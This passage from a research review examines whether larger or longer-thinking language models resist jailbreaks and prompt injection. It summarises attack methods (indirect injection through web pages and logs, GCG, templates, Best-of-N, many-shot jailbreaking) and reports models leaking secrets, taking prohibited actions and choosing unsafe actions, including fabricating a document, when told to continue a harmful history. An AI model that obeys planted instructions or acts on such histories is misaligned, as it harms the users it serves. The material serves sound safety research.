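Participants made direct attacks by typing them into the chat, and indirect attacks by hiding instructions in material that the agent would read while working for someone else, such as a web page or a log file. The table shows the success rates, counted per session.

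| Type of violation | Direct | Indirect |
|---|---|---|
| Revealing confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Adopting a goal that overrides its safety rules | 7.0% | not tested |
| Producing prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| Taking a prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| All | 5.7% | 27.1% |

The direct attacks for prohibited content most resemble ordinary tests of refusal, and they succeeded least often of all the tests of content. Indirect attacks test whether the agent can work out whose instructions to follow, so a model that refuses every harmful request from its user could still fail. A model's overall attack success rate combines both kinds of attack.

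Participants made every model violate every kind of policy, and more than 62,000 attempts succeeded. This is weak evidence against the forecast about human attackers, because each combination of model and scenario received almost 1,900 attempts on average, enough to expose even a rare weakness. The session rates are more informative. They varied between developers, and Anthropic's Claude models were the most robust.

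### Size and ability in the competition

The organisers then chose 4,700 successful attacks and ran them on 19 models, including some that hadn't been in the competition. One attempt per scenario produced violations in 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model. With ten attempts, the rate was close to 100% for most models.

They compared each model's score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, with its average vulnerability to attacks developed on other models. They found a "non-negligible negative correlation", meaning that more capable models tended to be less vulnerable. But they concluded that there was little or no consistent link, because some pairs of models didn't fit this pattern.

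In one such pair, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini had similar ability but very different robustness. The comparison isn't quite fair, because o4-mini hadn't been in the competition and nobody had searched for attacks on it. But if the average leaves out each model's own attacks, both were tested only with attacks developed on other models.

The other pair, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, is a more direct test of scale. GPT-4.5 is about ten times as large and scored higher on ability tests, but the difference in robustness was much smaller. Attacks that worked on one model also often worked on the other. If GPT-4.5 had relied much less on surface features, many of the attacks that worked on GPT-4o should have failed on it. Both models come from OpenAI, so similar safety training could explain their shared weaknesses. That would mean training had more influence than a tenfold difference in size.

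These exceptions show that ability alone doesn't determine how robust a model is, but more capable models can still be somewhat more robust on average. Developers with capable models may also do more safety training, which could explain the correlation, as it could for Panfilov and colleagues' targets. The competition's evidence for scale is therefore, at best, a weak trend with an uncertain cause.

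In a small comparison within one model family, the larger model resisted a reusable attack more often. The same text worked in 58% of scenarios on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and still worked in 45% on the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro.

### From minutes to hours

A success rate stops being useful when every system eventually fails. AISI instead records how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats a system's safeguards across a range of harmful requests.

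AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers tests that began in November 2023. The experts found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested, but the time they needed was growing for certain models and kinds of request. The largest reported increase was for requests that could help someone misuse biology, where the time rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. Computer Weekly reports that the time rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models.

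This is the best evidence that skilled human attackers are finding some systems harder to break. The experts learn from each system they break, so if anything the increase understates how much the defences improved. The increase doesn't show that human attackers are becoming ineffective, since a few hours of work is little to someone planning a serious crime.

The increase AISI reports is much weaker as evidence about size or ability. A general improvement in judgement should make a model harder to attack on many subjects, but AISI reports the increase for particular models and kinds of request, and developers have concentrated their efforts on one of those subjects, biological misuse. In its announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the UK government added that protection still varied across companies. Both facts suggest that the gains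 depend heavily on where a developer chooses to direct its efforts.

### The model or the filter?

A company that runs a model on its own computers can add other defences, most commonly a filter that blocks prompts or replies that look harmful. An attacker then has to get past both the model's refusals and the filter with the same input, and a test of the whole system measures the two defences together.

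A filter can make a system much more robust without changing the model. For example, if one attempt in 100 gets a harmful answer from a model, the developer might add a filter that catches 39 out of every 40 of those answers. If the two defences fail independently, only one attempt in 4,000 succeeds, and an attacker working at the same speed needs 40 times as long, even though the model's refusals depend on wording as much as before. AISI measured the same increase for biological misuse. In practice, the gain may be smaller, because a disguise that gets past the model may also get past the filter.

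Rejection sampling acts much like a filter, with a separate model examining the replies and holding back the worst. In their 2022 experiment, Ganguli and colleagues found that it gave about the same protection at every model size. On the harmlessness score, RLHF, which changes the model itself, matched it only at 52B. By that measure, a 2.7B model with a second 2.7B model checking its replies was about as hard to attack as an RLHF model 19 times its size.

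Rejection sampling had to generate 16 replies for every two that the tester saw, and Ganguli and colleagues thought that it often stayed harmless by being evasive. Because it picks the replies with the highest harmlessness scores, measuring harmlessness by those scores favours it, as it does RLHF. But the testers' own ratings also put rejection sampling ahead, so its advantage doesn't depend on the score alone.

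To measure how much a larger model contributes to protection, a tester would have to attack a small and a large model behind the same filter, then attack both again with the filter off. Outsiders can seldom do this with a commercial system, because the company controls the filter. They can do it with a downloadable model, but an attacker can also run that model without the filter, which leaves only the model's own refusals as protection.

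## Tests that vary the attacker's budget, the model's thinking time and the context

Anyone who runs a downloadable model can attack it as many times as their computers allow. Its resistance therefore depends partly on how much compute the attacker uses, and a success rate measured at a single budget can misrepresent the effect of model size. Comparisons between model sizes can also change with how long the model thinks and what else is in the prompt.

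### What it costs to attack a larger model

Ehghaghi and colleagues attacked three sizes of Qwen2.5 chat model with 200 harmful requests, allowing up to ten steps per request. After each step, they recorded the share of requests that had produced a harmful answer and the average number of operations used by then. They plotted the share against the operations to get a risk-compute curve for each model, and summarised each curve by the average number of operations at which the share reaches 50%.

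They used three attacks. GCG is the gradient-based search from Howe and colleagues' experiments. The refinement attack uses a second model to rewrite the request after each failure. The template attack uses the least compute, and at each step it puts the request into a randomly chosen published template that disguises it. The compute figures below are in trillions of operations.

| Qwen2.5 model | Cost to 50%, GCG | Cost to 50%, refinement | Cost to 50%, templates | Success in ten steps, GCG | Success in ten steps, refinement | Success in ten steps, templates |
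|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 20 | 16 | 8 | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| 3B | 174 | 34 | 13 | 81% | 97% | 98% |
| 7B | 400 | 39 | 23 | 73% | 97% | 94% |

GCG takes 20 times as many resources against the largest model as against the smallest, while the template attack takes only 2.8 times as many. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that size protects well against resource-intensive attacks but poorly against attacks that need few resources.

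Most of the 20-fold rise comes from the extra compute needed to run a larger model, as in Howe and colleagues' figures. A GCG step on the 7B model takes about 15 times as many operations as one on the 0.5B model, so greater resistance accounts for a factor of only about 1.3. The fall in GCG's success rate from 99% to 73% is better evidence that size helps, because the attack ran for the same number of steps on all three models.

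The compute figures for the template attack are harder to interpret. They should include the judge, an 8B model that reads about 2,000 tokens at each step. By the paper's formula, one reading takes about 30 trillion operations, which is more than the total compute reported for this attack at any model size.

The success rates are a safer guide, but they understate the difference between models because they are so close to 100%. If every request had the same chance of success at each step, a 99% success rate after ten steps would mean a 37% chance per step, and 94% would mean 25%, a difference that an attacker would notice with one try but not with ten.

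An attacker can also save compute by searching for inputs on a small model and using them on a larger one. Ehghaghi and colleagues ran the GCG search on the 0.5B model and tried the resulting inputs on the newer Qwen3 8B. They worked for 15% of the requests, though further search steps on the small model soon stopped helping.

Training affected the template attack's success rate more than model size did. Tulu 3, an open 8B model, is available at each stage of its training. The attack succeeded on 50% of requests after the model was trained to imitate good answers, 67% after it was trained on preferences between answers, and 90% after a final stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers.

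Extra safety training can also make a model more robust to one attack and less robust to another. In Qwen3 4B, it lowered the success rate of refinement from 98% to 75% but raised GCG's from 36% to 67%. Even under refinement, the version without the extra training was more robust at small budgets, so a small-budget test would have wrongly favored it against an attacker with a large budget.

### Repeated tries when some requests are harder than others

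The earlier formula for repeated tries, 1 − (1 − p)^N, applies to one request with a chance p of success per try. A test set contains many requests with different values of p, so its success rate is an average:

success after N tries = average over requests of [1 − (1 − p)^N]

Suppose a set has two requests, and an attacker's chance of success on each try, p, is 0.1 for one and 0.001 for the other. The average success rate is about 5% after one try. After a hundred tries, the attacker has almost certainly succeeded on the first request but has only a 9.5% chance of having done so on the second, so the average is 55%. A tester who knew only the 5% figure and applied it to both requests would have predicted 99%.

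Suppose another model has a p of 0.03 on both requests. It looks safer after one try, with 3% attack success compared with 5%, but much less safe after a hundred tries, with 95% compared with 55%. Comparing a small model with a large one at a single budget can therefore mislead, because the ranking may reverse at a different budget.

In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini. The attack that did worse with one try per request was ahead by the fifteenth try.

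The formula also explains why most successes come early. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), the first step of one search attack produced 247 of its 477 successes against Claude Fable 5. The study concludes that extra computation brings an attacker diminishing returns. That is true of each additional step, but it doesn't show that the remaining requests are safe, because an attack that would eventually succeed on every request would still succeed on the easy ones first.

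Judging errors also accumulate over repeated tries. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) points out that if a judge marks a safe reply as harmful with probability f, and its errors are independent, it will do so at least once in N tries with probability 1 − (1 − f)^N. When f is 1%, that probability reaches 63% after 100 tries. If the judge makes this error more often on small models' confused replies, a test with many tries will exaggerate how much model size improves robustness.

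### The power law and its correction

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, measured success over a very wide range of budgets. They made small random changes to the text of 159 harmful requests, up to 10,000 times each, and read every reply that the judge had flagged. Success on Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 41% after 100 tries and 78% after 10,000. For most models, the results roughly followed a power law:

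−log(success after N tries) ≈ a × N^(−b)

When the attack success rate is high, the left side is close to the share of requests for which no attack has worked yet. Based on the two figures above, the left side roughly halved for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with each tenfold increase in tries.

Altering the text of a request worked much better than repeating it unchanged. After 500 tries, the altered requests had succeeded 22 times as often as the unaltered ones on GPT-4o and 3.5 times as often on Gemini 1.5 Pro. These models' refusals therefore depended on trivial features of the text as well as on chance.

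Larger models resisted better when Hughes and colleagues presented the requests as altered images. After 7,200 tries, the attack succeeded on 56% of requests with GPT-4o and 67% with GPT-4o-mini, and on 25% with Gemini 1.5 Pro and 46% with the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash. Differences between generations can be larger than these differences between sizes: the attack succeeded on 33% of requests with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 88% with the older Claude 3 Opus.

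A power law is puzzling here because the chance of resisting repeated attempts at a single request shrinks exponentially. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that all N attempts fail is (1 − p)^N. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) found that individual requests follow this exponential curve, and explained the power law in the average across requests by how p varies between them.

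After N tries, nearly all requests with p well above 1/N have failed, and nearly all those with p well below 1/N have survived. The surviving share is therefore roughly the share of requests with p below 1/N. If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, average survival is exactly 1/(N + 1), which is 10% after 9 tries and 1% after 99. If more requests have a p close to zero, survival falls more slowly. In general, when the share of requests with p below x is proportional to x^b for small x, survival falls in proportion to N^(−b).

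Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the power law requires a spread of this shape near zero. Llama 3 8B didn't have one, since attacks succeeded on every request within the budget, and the success rate against it rose faster than a power law.

Feng and colleagues turned this into a forecasting method. They fitted a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1, to the results of 100 tries per request. They then used it to predict the success rate after 1,000 tries, with an average error of under 2 percentage points.

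*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) corrects the power law by finding that the exponent b changes with the number of tries, rising in the data from about 0.1 at two tries to above 2 after several hundred. The logarithm of p follows roughly a bell curve across requests. This distribution has fewer extremely small values of p than a power law needs, so a power law fitted at small budgets will predict too little success at large ones. Hughes and colleagues had already noticed that their forecasts were too low for the models on which the attack did best.

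The second correction concerns an earlier report that attack success switches to an exponential curve at very large budgets. According to Biroli, this can happen just because the test set is finite. Once only the hardest request is left, the average follows that request's exponential curve. When Biroli used larger sets of requests, the switch came later.

Biroli tested five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, mostly by adding random noise to the model's internal representation of the request. Other attacks may produce different curves. For one combined attack, *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) found that some requests failed on nearly every try and many others never failed in a hundred tries, a split that a single Beta distribution can't represent.

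Biroli's fitted values for two Qwen2.5 chat models give a realistic version of the two-request example. They imply that a single try succeeds about 5% of the time on average against both the 3B and the 7B model. After a hundred tries, the success rate would be about 97% against the 3B model but only about 63% against the 7B model, because p varies much more between requests for the 7B model. It has more requests on which attacks succeed very easily and more on which they hardly ever succeed.

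The starting rates are similar because Biroli chose the amount of noise for each model to give a low success rate. The comparison therefore can't show how the two sizes withstand an identical attack. The judge also flagged too many replies as harmful. Human reviewers found that only 14% of those it flagged from the 3B model were. But the example shows how two models that look equally safe after one try can have very different attack success rates after a hundred.

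### Longer thinking as a defence

In Howe and colleagues' experiments with adversarial training, the compute needed for attacks grew more slowly than the compute needed for defence. Zaremba and colleagues tried a different defence, letting the model reason for longer before it answers. They tested OpenAI's o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini, neither of which had special training against the attacks.

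Many of the tests used simple arithmetic. The prompt included an instruction to ignore a marked passage, and the attacker could write anything in that passage to try to make the model give a particular wrong answer. Stronger attacks succeeded more often, but at any fixed strength the success rate tended towards zero as the model thought for longer. Longer thinking also reduced the attacker's success rate to zero in most tests where a web page contained planted instructions.

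Zaremba and colleagues applied 35 published attacks to 60 harmful requests and scored each model by its worst replies. The scores improved almost steadily with more thinking time.

The researchers also asked 40 human testers to attack o1-preview at five levels of thinking, without telling them which level they faced. At each level, the testers kept going until they had 20 successful prompts, which the researchers then tried at the other levels.

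| Measure | Least thinking | Second level | Third level | Fourth level | Most thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average tries per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Success of prompts found at other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

Human attackers needed about twice as much effort to succeed when the model had the most thinking time as when it had the least. The averages are rough because each level had only 20 successful attacks, and they don't show a clear difference among the three middle levels. The results suggest that more thinking time helps moderately against human attackers, but much less than in the arithmetic tests, where attack success fell to zero.

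Longer thinking didn't always help. When an attacking model could reword harmful requests freely, the attacker succeeded within a few tries at every thinking level. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to the grading, because the judge compared each reply with the original request even when the reworded one asked only for permissible information. That is probably part of the explanation, but when Karne checked answers to softened requests against the original aims, most were still harmful.

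Another attack got the model to think less, which removed the protection that longer thinking gave. It worked much better on o1-mini than on the larger o1-preview. Longer thinking also did not always help. At all but the lowest level, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases where the model thought longest than in a typical case.

### What later work confirmed and disputed

In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on twelve open reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They directly controlled the length of the reasoning, varying it from 100 to 16,000 tokens.

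Longer reasoning helped the models ignore instructions planted in a document and protect a secret in the prompt. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, ignored the planted instructions about 35% of the time with the shortest reasoning and 75% with the longest. It kept the secret around 60% of the time with the shortest reasoning and 80% with the longest. Refusals of harmful requests hardly changed, and Qwen3 8B refused about 70% of these requests at every reasoning length.

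The difference probably arises because the prompts in the first two tests included instructions on what to ignore or protect, so further reasoning gave the model more chances to identify and apply them. A plain harmful request includes no such rule, so the model has to rely on its safety training, and the request may be ambiguous. Zaremba and colleagues likewise found the clearest benefits in tasks with unambiguous rules.

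Wu and colleagues also found that longer reasoning can become a weakness if attackers can read it. They counted a failure whenever the reasoning contained the secret, the planted goal or harmful material. By that measure, one 14B model's resistance to planted instructions fell from about 90% to below 20% as its reasoning got longer. A secret that appears in readable reasoning has leaked, but a planted instruction that appears only there may do no damage.

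Results conflict more sharply across studies that switch reasoning on and off. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) gave three sizes of Qwen3 the same 2,000 harmful queries with and without reasoning.

| Qwen3 model | Harmful answers, reasoning off | Harmful answers, reasoning on | Log-odds shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 35.4% | 41.4% | 0.3 |
| 14B | 32.3% | 35.6% | 0.1 |
| 32B | 30.9% | 41.5% | 0.5 |

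The larger models gave slightly fewer harmful answers without reasoning, but with reasoning the 32B model was no safer than the 8B model. In *SafeRBench* (2025), by contrast, reasoning made the middle sizes of Qwen3 safer but raised the risk in the smallest model and in the largest, which has 235 billion parameters. Both studies compared each model with and without reasoning, so the disagreement probably comes from their requests or judges.

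*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) also measured refusals of harmless requests, and found that reasoning did not improve the trade-off between resisting attacks and being useful. The reasoning tended to continue towards its initial decision instead of correcting it. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) found that longer reasoning could weaken the internal signal linked to refusal.

*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) offers a possible explanation for the mixed results. In its experiments, extra computation when answering improved robustness most in models that were already robust, and model size didn't explain this. The paper hypothesizes that reasoning helps more when the attacked input resembles something in the training data. If so, reasoning helps a model make fuller use of good safety training but can't replace it. This resembles the conditional argument for scale, with thinking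 time in place of model size.

### Learning from harmful examples

A model can also use its context to learn behaviour that its developer trained it to avoid. Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, soon after developers began allowing very long prompts. The attacker fills the prompt with examples of an assistant answering harmful questions, then asks a new one. In tests on Claude 2.0, five examples had no effect, while 256 worked consistently.

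The effect followed a power law in the number of examples, n:

−log(probability of the harmful answer) = C × n^(−α) + K

C depends on how unlikely the harmful answer is at the start, α measures how fast the model learns from the examples, and K is the level the curve approaches as the number of examples grows. If K is zero, halving the left side takes 16 times as many examples when α is 0.25, but only 4 times as many when α is 0.5.

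Anil and colleagues compared several sizes from the Claude 2.0 family but did not disclose their parameter counts. Larger models tended to need fewer examples to reach a given chance of a harmful answer, because they learned faster and so had a larger α. The researchers found similar power laws on harmless tasks such as trivia questions, which suggests that the attack uses the same ability that lets a model learn a new task from examples.

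Ordinary safety training made harmful answers less likely at the start but did not reduce α. Attackers therefore needed more examples, but larger models still learned faster from each one.

This attack is now mainly of historical interest. When Zaremba and colleagues tried it on the o1 models with plainly worded misuse requests, it succeeded less than 5% of the time. Putting the requests in the past tense raised the success rate to as much as 25%. Developers can evidently reduce the danger of a known attack, but the ability it relies on keeps improving.

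### One sentence and an unsafe history

Agents read long records of their own or other models' past actions. In *History Anchors* (2026), Rodríguez Salgado tested whether a record of harmful actions leads a model to act harmfully again. The model reads 100 scenarios, each describing three harmful past actions, and chooses the next action in each from two safe and two unsafe options. In one scenario, a student has bought a leaked exam paper and must decide whether to keep using it.

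Every model faced each scenario twice, with a different system prompt each time. One prompt only told the model to choose an action. The other added a sentence telling it to stay consistent with the strategy in the history. The table shows how often nine of the 17 models chose an unsafe action.

| Model | Without the sentence | With the sentence | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 4% | 7% | 3 |
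| GPT-5.4 mini | 0% | 22% | 22 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 93% | 93 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 96% | 96 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 14% | 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 98% | 98 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 91% | 91 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 41% | 100% | 59 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 100% | 24 |

The models often did more than continue. In a scenario about a thesis, 13 models chose an unsafe action, and nine of them chose the worst one, fabricating a document.

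The sentence had this effect only when combined with the harmful history. When all three past actions were safe, no model chose an unsafe action more than 8% of the time. Changing the order of the options made little difference to the rate of unsafe actions when the sentence was included.

How many harmful past actions it took to change a model's choices varied widely between models from different developers. With one harmful past action, Gemini 3.1 Pro always chose an unsafe action, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 44% of the time, and GPT-5.5 did so at most 3% of the time. With two, GPT-5.5 chose an unsafe action 76% of the time. Gaps this large between leading models are more likely to reflect differences in training than in ability.

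The experiment provides only limited evidence about size. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish parameter counts, so Rodríguez Salgado ranked each company's models by product tier instead. The trend also isn't uniform. Opus, the highest Claude tier, changed slightly less than Sonnet, and the Gemini models were already choosing unsafe actions before the sentence was added. Rodríguez Salgado also switched off reasoning where possible, so it is unclear whether the leading models would have reconsidered with it on.

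Each model also answered each version only once. When a second experiment included the same combination of three harmful actions and the consistency sentence, Opus chose unsafely in about 70% of scenarios, compared with 91% in the first experiment. GPT-5.4 mini did so in 5%, compared with 22%. Differences of 20 points are therefore unreliable, but the gap between GPT-5.4 nano and GPT-5.5 is far larger.

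The small models usually chose a safe action, and they kept doing so when told to be consistent with a harmful history. Guessing doesn't explain this, because random choices would have been unsafe half the time. The models may have put safety ahead of the instruction, or they may have failed to work out what consistency required. A harmless version of the test, in which consistency calls for an odd but innocent choice, would help distinguish these explanations. If the small models ignored the instruction there too, their apparent safety would come from weakness at following instructions.

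### Better use of context can help either side

These results have a common explanation, which is that a more able model, or one with more time to think, is better at working out from its context what to do and then doing it. In Zaremba and colleagues' arithmetic tests, using the context well meant resisting the attack, because the prompt contained an instruction to ignore the attacker's passage. It meant doing harm in Rodríguez Salgado's scenarios, where the prompt contained an instruction to continue a harmful strategy. In Anil and colleagues' tests, the model could learn what to do only from the examples.

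Something similar happened in Hindsight Neglect, where small models weren't misled by a pattern in the examples because they couldn't detect it. The capability-gap curve leaves out the possibility that lower ability can protect a model, since every gain in the target's ability counts as a disadvantage to the attacker.

Even if larger models understand text better, as the case for scale holds, that understanding would not protect them against these attacks. To continue a harmful strategy, GPT-5.5 had to understand the history, recognise the strategy and pick the action that fitted it. Its choices without the extra sentence show that it could also identify the safe options. It failed because it put consistency ahead of avoiding harm, and better understanding of the text doesn't determine which of the two a model puts first.

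Scale should therefore help most against attacks that rely on the model misunderstanding a request, but it may help attackers whose methods rely on the model following its context closely. To make larger models resist the second kind of attack, developers have to train them to obey only certain parts of the context and to refuse some instructions even when they are clear.
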